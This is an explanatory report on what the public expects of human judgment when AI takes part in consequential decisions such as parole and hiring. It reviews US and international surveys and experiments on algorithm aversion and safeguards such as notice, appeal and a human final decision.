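# What the public expects of human judgment when AI takes part in morally consequential decisions

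## Automated decisions, human safeguards and how opinion about them is measured

Prisons, employers, hospitals and armies use computer systems to help decide what happens to particular people. Some are simple scoring formulas. Others are artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, programs that learn from large amounts of data and can argue a case in plain language. Many of the decisions are morally consequential, meaning that they seriously affect a person's life, liberty, health or livelihood and require a judgment of what is right or deserved as well as a prediction of what will happen. For about a decade, pollsters and social scientists have asked the public how large a part a machine should play in such decisions and what protection the people affected should have. The answers depend a good deal on what arrangement respondents have in mind, so it helps to take one decision and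 vary only the machine's part in it.

### One parole decision, four degrees of automation

Parole is release from prison under supervision before the sentence ends. People can decide it without a machine, as they can under New York's parole statute (New York State Senate, *Procedures for the conduct of the work of the state board*, 2025). One or more members of the parole board interview the prisoner in person and consider the prisoner's conduct, plans and crime, along with any statement from the victim. If they refuse parole, they must give the prisoner detailed written reasons within two weeks and set a date for reconsideration no more than two years away.

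In advisory use, the system gives a score, prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. New York's parole board works this way. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Parole release decision-making* requires the board to be guided by a risk assessment, which estimates from a prisoner's record how likely a new offence is. The board may depart from the scores, but when it refuses release against them, it must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that prisoner. A bill in the New York State Assembly would add judicial review of those reasons. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, reviewed 35 states and found that most boards consult a risk score at some point and commonly deviate from it. In every month of the data, the boards in Alabama and West Virginia granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended.

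Hawaii comes close to a third arrangement, in which a machine decides and a human can overrule it. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Parole procedure; release on parole; terms of parole, recommitment, and reparole*, a prisoner whom the instrument rates as low risk "shall be granted parole" at the end of the minimum sentence. The score sets the default, but there is still a hearing, and the paroling authority can refuse parole for good cause, or on listed grounds such as serious misconduct in prison or a pending felony charge.

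Full automation means that the system's output takes effect without a person deciding or approving the case. Louisiana has fully automated only refusals of parole. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Committee on parole, Board of Pardons* makes a low-risk rating a condition of parole, along with a clean disciplinary record for three years and several other requirements. A prisoner with a moderate or high rating gets no hearing, regardless of what the committee might have thought of the case. A prisoner with a low rating still needs the unanimous vote of the members present. Hawaii, by contrast, relies on the score to release people.

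In April 2025 ProPublica, working with Verite News, described two Louisiana prisoners with the same moderate rating and similar criminal histories. Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021, when the score was still advisory. His warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member asked whether the instrument "might be wrong", and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, had a hearing set for September 2024. Two months before it, he learned by letter that his rating had made him ineligible under the new law. Allen has since stayed sober and kept a job, but this does not prove the score wrong, since many people with a moderate rating never reoffend. Unlike Alexander, Allen could contest his rating before people who had the power to disregard it.

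The score caused at least 70 cancellations in the law's first four and a half months, but its role in the law's wider effect is harder to determine. In January 2026 ProPublica counted 714 parole hearings in Governor Jeff Landry's two years in office, down from 1,785 in the two years before. However, the law also tightened the disciplinary requirement, and the board's director points to an earlier reform that had already led to the release of many eligible prisoners.

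Automating these decisions does not require advanced technology. LSU, the state university whose researchers helped build Louisiana's instrument, says its newer algorithms were produced with logistic regression, a decades-old method that calculates a probability from a handful of weighted facts. Newer systems are also being tested on such decisions, and *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. The degree of automation depends on the legal force of the output, so a crude formula with a binding result can automate a decision more fully than a sophisticated model used only for advice.

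### Where prediction stops

New York's standard for release has a predictive part and a moral part. The board must find a reasonable probability that the prisoner will live at liberty without breaking the law. It must also find that release will not "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for law. A formula based on enough past cases can help estimate the probability, but data on reoffending cannot determine how long a robbery should keep someone in prison, because that depends on what the crime deserves.

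Most parole law contains a similar mixture. In 24 of the 35 states that Wang studied, the core standard is the probability that the prisoner will obey the law, or something very close to it, yet all 35 require the board to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both. Wang thinks this is a mistake because the judge has already punished the crime, and a board that considers it again imposes a second sentence. On that view, parole should depend on little besides readiness for release, and the case for letting a good predictor decide would be stronger.

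Even then a moral question would remain. Experts quoted by ProPublica explain that an instrument may predict that 40 of 100 prisoners will reoffend without identifying which 40. Somebody has to decide whether such odds justify holding all 100, and which facts may count. Most of the factors in Louisiana's instrument, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations, are past facts that a prisoner can no longer change. When a legislature turns the rating into a cut-off, it decides these questions once for everyone, and nobody reconsiders them for each prisoner.

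### The safeguards

Surveys and experiments ask about six protections in particular:

- A human final decision means that a person settles each case, whatever the system recommends.
- Notice means that people learn that an AI system is taking part in a decision about them.
- An explanation gives the person the reasons for the outcome in his or her own case.
- An opt-out lets the person ask from the start for a human, and not an AI system, to handle the case.
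- An appeal is a new examination of the case by a human, at the person's request, after the decision.
- A bias audit is an independent check of the system's results across groups, such as men and women.

People need notice that a system is in use before they can opt out of it, and an explanation of its reasons to appeal effectively. Having a human make the final decision protects people without their having to request it, provided the human really decides. An official who lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome provides only nominal review. Even an official who has all three may accept the machine's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

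A bias audit works on the system as a whole. It may lead to a fairer formula for next year's applicants but leave every earlier refusal in place. The Hawaii State Legislature provides protections for both the individual case and the system. The prisoner gets notice of the hearing, a lawyer (at public expense if necessary) and written reasons for a refusal, and the corrections department must validate the instrument's accuracy at least every five years. Validation differs from a bias audit because an instrument can be accurate overall and still err more often about one group than another. Alexander knew that a score had decided his case and what the score was, but he had no one to take it up with.

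People value these protections partly for procedural fairness, which is how fair they find the way a decision is made, apart from its result. Allen would have had a hearing even if the board had refused him, and he might have thought the refusal fair. Researchers can isolate this by holding the result constant and asking people to rate the procedure. High ratings don't show that a safeguard improves decisions, because it can make a process feel fairer without correcting any wrong ones.

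### Reading a poll

An opinion poll can go wrong in its sample or in its questions. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true figure by chance. A quota sample consists of volunteers, usually from commercial online panels, recruited until the sample matches the population on chosen traits such as age and sex. It can still differ from the population on other traits, such as ease with computers, which could well affect opinions about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports the sampling methods of 112 studies in a database of research on AI opinion. Only 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or statistical adjustments, and 43% recruited people online with neither.

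Good quota samples are still useful. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. It then reweighted the answers by other traits, including education and internet use. These steps correct some of the obvious distortions, but the respondents are still volunteers rather than a random sample, so large gaps in such a survey are more reliable than differences of a few points.

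The wording of a question determines which arrangement people are judging. "Should AI be used in parole decisions?" covers everything from advising on the decision, as in New York, to barring parole, as in Louisiana, so two respondents who answer no may be rejecting different things. The answer options matter as much. In an example Dreksler and colleagues take from Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% saw the two as about equal. Reporting only the first two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one and omit the largest group. Similarly, a poll that offers only "human" and "AI" misses people who might have chosen AI advice with a human decision. But a middle option also attracts respondents who have never thought about the matter and want a safe answer.

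### Reading an experiment

In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads one short description, picked at random from several versions. Half might read that a parole board denied a prisoner parole, and half that an algorithm denied the same prisoner parole on the same record. Respondents then rate how fair the decision was. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the change in the description.

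The weakness is that changing one detail can also change what readers assume about others. Readers of the "algorithm" version may also assume that nobody met the prisoner, that no reasons were available and that an appeal would be hopeless. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013) note in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* that a classical survey experiment cannot identify which parts of a complex description produce its effect. Their remedy was the conjoint experiment, until then little used in political science, in which respondents compare options, often two side by side, whose features all vary at random. For example, one parole system might use a human decision-maker, allow no appeal and have a 10% error rate, while the other uses an algorithm, allows an appeal and has a 5% error rate. With thousands of such choices, researchers can separate the effect of each feature from the rest.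 In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on AI regulation, 14,239 people judged nine pairs of proposals each, or 256,302 proposals in all.

The usual result is the average marginal component effect, the mean change in the probability of choice when one feature replaces another. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it with the other features held fixed and then averaged over all their combinations. In symbols:

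AMCE = E[ Ȳ(new, A) − Ȳ(old, A) ]

Here Ȳ is the average probability that respondents choose an option, "new" and "old" are the two versions of the feature, A stands for all the other features, and E is the average over their combinations. An invented example:

Respondents choose parole systems with a right of appeal 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time, so the average marginal component effect of adding the appeal is 16 percentage points.

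The 58% and the 42% are marginal means, which some studies report instead. Neither figure is the share of people who want an appeal. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed that the effect can even contradict the majority's preference, because it combines how many people hold a view with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 60 people in 100 mildly like a feature, which raises their chance of choosing an option by 5 points, and 40 detest it, which lowers theirs by 30. The average effect is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 30, or minus 9 points, for a feature that most people like. This average is the right measure for finding which package would attract more choices overall, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know what most people prefer.

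### The claim of a middle position

In brief, the claim to be tested is that the public does not rule out using AI in morally consequential decisions, but does not accept that AI should make them alone and wants particular safeguards when it takes part. This claim could mislead in two ways.

An average near the middle of the scale may describe few of the respondents. If half of them give AI in parole the lowest mark out of five and half the highest, the mean is three, the same as if everybody had answered three. The Rutgers figures give some reason to worry about this, since fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised in areas such as hiring, loans or parole, while 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, want no AI involved. Researchers can address the problem by looking at the spread of answers and, in experiments, by estimating effects for separate groups.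 *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) did this for a conjoint experiment on immigration, using a statistical model that sorted respondents into two or three clusters by their pattern of choices and estimated the effects within each.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it, and that opposition does not show how a person will act. Few survey questions cover behaviour. In their database, only 7% do, while 88% concern beliefs and evaluations. Someone who insists on a right of appeal may never appeal, and someone who prefers a human decision may take the automated route when it is a month faster. Conjoint experiments raise a related difficulty, which *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) attributes to attention and salience.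 A table with a row for "right of appeal" draws respondents' attention to something they might never have looked for in life. Parole hardly allows a test of behaviour, since prisoners do not choose the system that judges them. An online panel is also unlikely to reach a man like Alexander, who is in prison and cannot read.

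## National surveys on letting AI assist or decide

In the summer of 2026, Rutgers asked Americans what role AI should have in five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Respondents could let AI make the final decision unsupervised, let it assist a human, or give it no role. Because the survey offered the middle option, the answers are a good first test of whether the public wants AI to assist but not decide.

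### Where the median American stands

In hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final call and fewer than 10% would let it decide alone, so less than 44% accept some role for AI. Rutgers gives a range of 45% to 54% for wanting no AI. Even at the bottom of that range, the people who reject AI in hiring slightly outnumber those who accept it, though a lead that small amounts to a tie in a sample of volunteers. The gap is wider for parole, where only 26% would let AI assist, so fewer than 36% accept any role for it and at least 45% want none.

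The median respondent is the person in the middle when respondents are ranked by their willingness to use AI. Among those who gave one of these three answers, the median respondent wants no AI in parole decisions and is almost exactly on the border between no AI and AI advice in hiring. But the three shares do not add up to 100%. The remaining respondents make up between 2% and 21% of the sample in hiring and between 10% and 29% in parole, and they could change the median answer. If 45% reject AI and all the remaining respondents would tolerate AI advice, the median respondent tolerates it too.

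The announcement of the results is less specific about loans, college admission and medical priority. For these decisions, the same ranges leave a combined 36% to 55% for assistance and for people with no clear answer, so assistance might be the most popular answer for one of them. Outright rejection is the most popular answer for hiring and parole, and a majority holds that view on whichever decision drew the 54%.

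The evidence for a middle position is therefore much stronger on opposition to AI deciding alone than on acceptance of AI as an adviser. Between 79% and 88% oppose full automation in hiring, and 71% to 80% oppose it in parole, counting both those who want no AI and those who want it only to assist. Only a minority accept AI as an adviser in either case. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication professor at Rutgers and co-author of the study, describes people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI". That description fits about a third of Americans on hiring and a quarter on parole, or somewhat more if we include the few who would let AI decide alone.

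Advisory use may still be the arrangement that meets the least resistance. People who want no AI in parole decisions presumably dislike a binding score even more than an advisory one, so advisory use would easily win a vote against full automation. If undecided people didn't vote, advisory use would lose to a ban on AI in parole and roughly tie with one in hiring. A legislature that chose advisory use would be giving many people their second choice.

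### More use, no more confidence

Americans' confidence in AI to act in the public interest has not risen as more of them have used it. Between November 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from half to 72%, and the share of employed adults using AI at work rose from 32% to 44%. Over the same period, confidence remained at 46%, while the share who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

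Average confidence stayed flat, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. A reversal this large in under two years suggests that many people were judging the companies and politicians they associate with AI at least as much as the systems themselves. Majorities in both parties still want strict regulation, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

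The 27% of adults who use AI every day are about as likely to be worried about it as the whole sample (48% compared with 50%). They are more likely to say they understand the basics (82%, compared with 59% of all adults). But when Rutgers gave respondents 12 statements about AI to mark as accurate or inaccurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

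*Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (ROI-NJ, 2025) reports on the same research project's August 2025 survey of 1,728 New Jersey residents. AI use was higher in the state than in the country as a whole (74% against 68%), but only 7% to 9% of residents thought AI should make the final decision on the same five matters, much like the national figure a year later. This is a loose comparison, since it sets one state against the whole country in a different year, but it gives no sign that familiarity with AI makes people more willing to let it decide.

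### How wording moves the result

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans in two ways whether they trust AI to make ethical decisions, with very different results. In a poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens, "Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions?" Only 7% answered yes, 75% said no and 17% were not sure. Two months earlier, in its spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Of these, 5% chose "a great deal", 18% "a fair amount", 28% "not much" and 36% "not at all".

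The share with some real trust in AI is thus 23% on the scale and 7% on the yes-or-no question. Apparently, some people with a fair amount of trust do not answer yes when they have to choose between yes and no. Opinion could have soured between the two polls, but YouGov's poll of late July 2026, also reported as trust or no trust, found 11% trusting AI and 73% not trusting it. Given margins of error above three points, the two later polls barely differ from each other, while both are far from the result on the scale. YouGov did not assign the wordings at random, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording. Still, a journalist could report from nearly the same public either that three-quarters distrust AI on ethics or that only about a third distrust it completely.

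Answers to either wording reveal little about people's views on AI in parole or hiring. Respondents might take "ethical decisions" to mean a weapon choosing a target, or a chatbot advising someone about an ageing parent. The question is also about AI making the decision, so someone who wants AI to advise a judge could consistently answer no.

YouGov's spring survey also asked how AI compares with people who do various jobs professionally. The answers help separate doubts about AI's competence from objections to AI making the decision. The figures below combine "about equal" and the two answers above it into one group, and the two answers below it into another.

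| Task | AI at least equal now | AI worse now | AI at least equal in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 38% | 49% | 34% |
| Choosing job candidates | 32% | 50% | 37% | 42% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 58% | 25% | 56% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 57% | 26% | 52% |

About a third of Americans think AI is at least as good as a professional at choosing job candidates, but fewer than a tenth in the Rutgers survey said it should hire unsupervised. The samples differ, but these figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of people who rate AI that highly would still not let it decide alone. Doubts about AI's ability cannot explain their position. Such doubts could explain opposition among the 50% who think AI is worse than a professional at choosing candidates, and an even larger share think it is worse in court cases.

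Those doubts may be easing slowly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who rate AI worse than people at driving a car, giving financial advice or giving medical advice had fallen by five to seven points since 2023. Most of the shift was towards saying AI does these tasks "about as well" as people. But on every task Gallup asked about in both years, Americans who rated AI worse than people outnumbered those who rated it better. YouGov's respondents do not expect AI to get much better at ethical decisions in the next ten years.

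Survey questions can also stipulate that the AI is competent, to set aside doubts about its accuracy. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether they would rely on AI alone, a human alone, or both to read medical scans if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. While 81% chose both, 14% preferred the human alone and 3% the AI alone. The 14% show algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even where an algorithm does as well or better. The 81% are harder to interpret. They may want a second opinion to catch the AI's mistakes, or they may simply find a doctor's presence comforting.

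The middle option wins by a wide margin here, whereas 34% of the Rutgers respondents chose it for hiring and 26% for parole. Part of the difference must come from the subject, since what a scan shows is a question of fact and whether a prisoner deserves release is not. Quinnipiac also assured respondents that the machine worked, and its "combination" didn't specify who would decide if the doctor and the software disagreed, so respondents could choose it while imagining almost any division of labour. The Rutgers option was more demanding because respondents had to accept both AI in the process and a human making the final decision.

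The phrase "human control" is broader still. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most Democrats and Republicans shared this concern. The result is weak evidence that people want humans to make parole or hiring decisions, because the survey appeared amid public alarm about powerful systems escaping their makers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, explained his answer with the film *Terminator*. Someone who fears that outcome may still have no objection to an algorithm approving loans.

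### Notice and a right to a human

The surveys come closest to agreement on whether people should be told when AI is used. In the Rutgers survey, 76% say employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% say the same of companies making decisions about customers, and 77% say it of schools evaluating students. Fewer than 6% disagree with any of these. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 72% say it is extremely or very important for a health care provider to tell them when it uses AI in their care.

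People can want to be told about AI in hiring and still oppose its use. If 76% want employers to disclose AI and at least 45% want no AI in hiring, then at least 21% of all respondents hold both views. They may want disclosure so that they know what to object to, or as a fallback if employers use AI anyway. This is one reason that support for a safeguard cannot be taken as support for the practice it is meant to make acceptable.

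Johns Hopkins University researchers polled 2,122 US adults on a legal right to deal with a person instead of an AI. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (June 2026) reported that 73% wanted this right in government, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings and 79% in medical and mental health care. And 79% wanted it when an AI "decides against you". Respondents split roughly into thirds on whether AI is good, bad or a mixture, but support for the right crossed party lines and included people who use AI daily or view it favourably.

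The right to interact with another person resembles an opt-out before a decision and, if that person can reopen the case, an appeal after an adverse one. As the poll worded it, a benefits office could satisfy the right by providing a clerk who reads the refusal aloud but has no power to change it. Many respondents probably had more in mind. The poll does not show how many would insist on the right if it meant extra expense or a longer wait, because it mentioned neither, and people readily agree to a protection that appears to have no drawbacks.

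More people want a right to a human (79%) than want no AI at all (45% to 54%), but this doesn't show that the public prefers safeguards to a ban. Someone who would ban AI from courts has every reason to want a right to a human there as well. To learn whether the right would change that person's mind, a pollster would have to ask whether AI becomes acceptable once the right exists.

### Danish opinion, from diagnosis to parking tickets

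The ethicists Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug and their colleagues tested whether people want protection mainly when the stakes are high. For *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (2023), they surveyed Danish adults in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. They invited 900 members of a panel designed by the polling company Kantar to represent the adult population, and 643 completed the questionnaire. Respondents considered eight decisions about themselves, in random order. For each decision, they rated whether they agreed that each of five protective features was important, on a scale from 1 ("completely agree") to 5 ("completely disagree").

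Lower numbers in the table therefore mean greater importance. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

| Decision | Knowing AI is involved | A human is responsible | Knowing AI does not discriminate | A human can explain it | Performs at least as well as a human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Police investigation of a burglary | 1.76 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.72 | 1.62 |
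| Early retirement pension | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Ambulance dispatch | 1.88 | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Nursery place | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| Consumer loan | 1.85 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Car insurance premium | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Parking ticket | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.81 |

The average score differs by only 0.3 between diagnosis and a parking ticket, on a scale four points long. Even for the ticket, every feature scores on the "agree" side of 2. Human responsibility is the feature most sensitive to the stakes. It ranks first for diagnosis and last for parking, and its score shifts by more than half a point. The score for knowing that the system does not discriminate hardly changes. This is also the most valued feature overall, which gives some support for bias audits, though individual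 drivers and patients would need to be told an audit's result to have the knowledge the item describes.

Women, older people and those with a gloomy view of AI's effects on society tended to rate the features as more important, though these differences were also small. Holm and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore not wait for a younger, better-informed public to stop caring about these features, and that similar preferences across public and private services are a reason not to write separate rules for each sector. The ratings give these conclusions limited support because nearly everyone rated everything as important, which left little room at the top of the scale to show that one feature matters more than another. Respondents also never had to give up an explanation to get a more accurate system, or wait longer for a human. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that their design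 cannot measure such trade-offs and recommend experiments that force a choice.

The item on human responsibility also doesn't fully support their conclusion that Danes want a human to make the final decision, because respondents agreed only that a human should be *responsible* for it. A hospital director can be responsible for an automated system, and liable for its errors, without looking at any patient's file. Some respondents surely took the phrase to mean that a human decides each case, but others may only have wanted someone to blame for errors.

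The Danish respondents also had no way to reject AI in the five items, since each item took an AI system as given and asked what should accompany it. The Rutgers survey shows how many might have rejected it, at least in America. The Danish survey shows that, when an AI system is taken as given, people want roughly the same protections for a decision about a parking fine as for one about a pension.

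### Thirty-five countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test of whether people in other countries share Americans' reluctance. It analyses answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, which a digital wellbeing programme based in Saudi Arabia collected online in the summer of 2023. Respondents agreed or disagreed, "strongly" or "somewhat", with statements about four roles, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor".

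On average across countries, 45% agreed to an AI doctor, 50% to an AI teacher for their child, 61% to a chatbot for talking through a minor mental health problem, and 76% to a companion for day-to-day tasks. Fewer people generally agreed to roles in which a mistake could do more harm. Women were less willing than men in every role, and the gap was widest for the doctor, where the researchers' model gives estimates of 49% for men and 35% for women. Trust in online information predicted willingness better than anything else the researchers measured, including loneliness and anxiety. People who were willing to use AI in one role also tended to be willing in the others, so such surveys partly measure a general readiness to rely on AI.

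The 45% figure for an AI doctor is far higher than the under 10% of Americans who would let AI alone set medical priority, largely because people were agreeing to different things. Patients can ignore a diagnosis from software or see a human doctor the next day, but they can't opt out of a low place on a waiting list assigned by an algorithm. The mental health item also specifies a minor problem. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe their subject as the delegation of social authority, but the statements are mostly about services a person would choose to use, and counting "somewhat agree" as willingness raises the totals further. The statements also include no option for human supervision, so the study can't show whether people in any of the 35 countries would favor that middle position.

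The survey can show that reluctance extends beyond the United States but is not universal. In the average country a majority declined the AI doctor, but agreement ranged from 26% in the least willing country to 71% in the most willing. For the teacher it ranged from 25% to 77%. Adjusting for differences in trust, mood and gender still left a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the countries at the two ends. Everyone in the sample was online, so the survey probably overstates willingness in places where many people are not, and it may misjudge the size of the gap. Even so, the spread is wide enough that the Rutgers percentages can't safely be taken to measure opinion outside the United States.

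## Experiments on why people object to machines making moral decisions

The national surveys show that few Americans would let AI decide alone about parole or hiring, but not why. People may doubt that machines are competent. They may think that only a being with a mind, able to understand and to feel, should make moral decisions. Or they may want a person who has to give reasons and take the blame. The difference matters for the future because making machines more accurate would settle doubts about competence but not the other two objections.

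### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

Much of the later research builds on nine studies that Bigman and Gray published in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). They recruited Americans and Canadians through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In most of the studies, one group read about a human making a grave decision and another read about a machine making it. Both groups then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether the law or anyone else should forbid it from deciding. The permissibility score is the average of the three ratings, with the last one reversed.

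In the driving study, participants read that a new car model would leave life-and-death decisions either to its human driver or to an autonomous computer program. The driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80, only slightly below the midpoint of 3. The gap is 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

The gap was just as large for parole decisions, where a state committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet scored 1.80. But the descriptions slightly favored the committee, which consisted of legal and mental health experts and members of the community, while CompNet did "calculations, estimates, and decision-making" for various government agencies. Some participants may have rated CompNet lower because nothing suggested it had any expertise in parole.

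Bigman and Gray suspected that people objected because of what they believe about minds. They asked participants how much the decision-maker could think (plan, foresee, communicate) and feel (pain, fear, compassion). The parole committee scored 3.88 for thinking, and CompNet scored 2.73. For feeling, the committee scored 3.70 and CompNet scored 1.20, close to the lowest possible score.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap in permissibility goes along with these differences. For each quality, it multiplies the difference between human and machine by the amount that permissibility rises with each extra point of that quality. For parole, the sum is:

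Gap linked to thinking = (3.88 − 2.73) × 0.68 = 0.78

Gap linked to feeling = (3.70 − 1.20) × 0.07 = 0.18

About 0.64 points of the gap remain, which is the estimated difference between a human and a machine rated equally on thinking and feeling. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other studies. In the two surgery studies, the parts linked to thinking and feeling add up to more than the whole gap, but the excess could be due to chance.

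| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap | Linked to thinking | Linked to feeling | Text denied the machine compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 | not measured | not measured | no |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | no |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | yes |
| Drone strike kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | yes |
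| Same strike, neutral text | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | no |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes together | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | yes |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 (not significant) | no |

Feeling mattered most when the text said that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty. When Bigman and Gray left that sentence out, thinking became more important, and for parole and the successful surgery it mattered more than feeling. But the questions about thinking included whether the decision-maker was intelligent, had foresight and could think things through. People who rated a machine low on these may only have meant that it would do the job badly. The analysis therefore cannot separate the view that a moral decision needs a mind from ordinary doubts about competence.

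Mediation also rests on correlations, and people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate it low on everything. Bigman and Gray have better evidence from a further experiment with 485 people. The decision-maker was always a human officer, Colonel Jones, who ordered a risky drone strike, and they varied how well he could think and feel. He scored 3.27 with a high ability to think and 2.71 with a low one, and the scores for feeling were almost the same (3.24 and 2.76). So people care about these capacities even in a human. But even with a low ability to think or feel, the officer still seems to have scored higher than CompNet, which scored 1.90 in a similar scenario.

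### Good outcomes and good records

Bigman and Gray tested whether people object to machines only because they expect bad results. They told some participants that the drone strike had killed a terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. This good outcome raised the average score from 2.37 to 3.08 but did not significantly narrow the gap between the officer and the machine. In the surgery scenario, a child faced permanent paralysis, the operation to treat it had a 5% chance of killing him, and his parents could not be reached. Even when the operation fully restored his movement, the doctor scored higher for having made the decision (3.43) than the machine did (2.71).

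Participants who accepted that the machine got one case right could still expect it to get the next one wrong. Study 9 addressed this by giving success rates. When the doctor and the machine both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine to make the surgery decision. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine. The other 28% showed clear algorithm aversion, since they preferred a doctor who would fail five times as often.

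A better record no longer made a significant difference when each participant saw only one decision-maker and rated whether it should be allowed to decide. All participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and some also read that this doctor or machine succeeded 95% of the time. Bigman and Gray take the result as a sign of how hard the aversion to machines is to overcome, but the better record did not significantly help the doctor either. People who judge one decision-maker in isolation apparently think about its right to decide and pay little attention to its success rate. Separate ratings are therefore a poor way to find out whether competence matters, and most of the nine studies used them.

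In Study 8, Bigman and Gray tried to make the machine seem more human. Participants heard a recording in which it spoke either in a flat computer voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive one, saying it had them. The expressive version raised its rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility score barely changed (2.29 and 2.43). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine claiming emotions may strike people as eerie, which would cancel any gain. A simpler possibility is that most listeners did not believe the machine, since its rating for feeling was still only 1.95 out of 5. The study therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a machine they believed had feelings.

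### When the machine only advises

In Study 7, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the machine. The sample was small, so the true share in favour of an advised doctor could be anywhere from about 55% to 73%, but the preference for a human decision is clear, since 96 of the 100 chose one. Support for machine advice was far higher here, and in Quinnipiac's question about medical scans, than Rutgers found for hiring or parole.

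A doctor who hears a machine's recommendation can still ignore it. The third who refused even advice may have feared that the doctor would defer to the machine, or objected to a machine having any part in the decision. The majority's reasons are also unclear. All three explanations predict their choice, since a doctor who makes the final decision can catch the machine's errors, has a mind and can take the blame.

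People also trust a machine's moral advice less than a human's when the advice is the same. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the people hiding in a cellar. They then read advice for or against the killing, with the same justification whether it came from a human expert or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame a person more for following its advice. The gap in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each participant agreed with the advice, and it appeared again in a second study of 1,030 people. But how much participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust much more strongly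 than whether the adviser was human.

When a human and an AI gave identical advice, people who agreed with the human tended to expect to agree again in future, while those who agreed with the AI were more inclined to treat its advice as a fluke. This supports the suspicion that the good outcomes in Bigman and Gray's experiments never removed doubts about the machine's competence, since people can approve of what a machine did and still doubt that it understood what it was doing.

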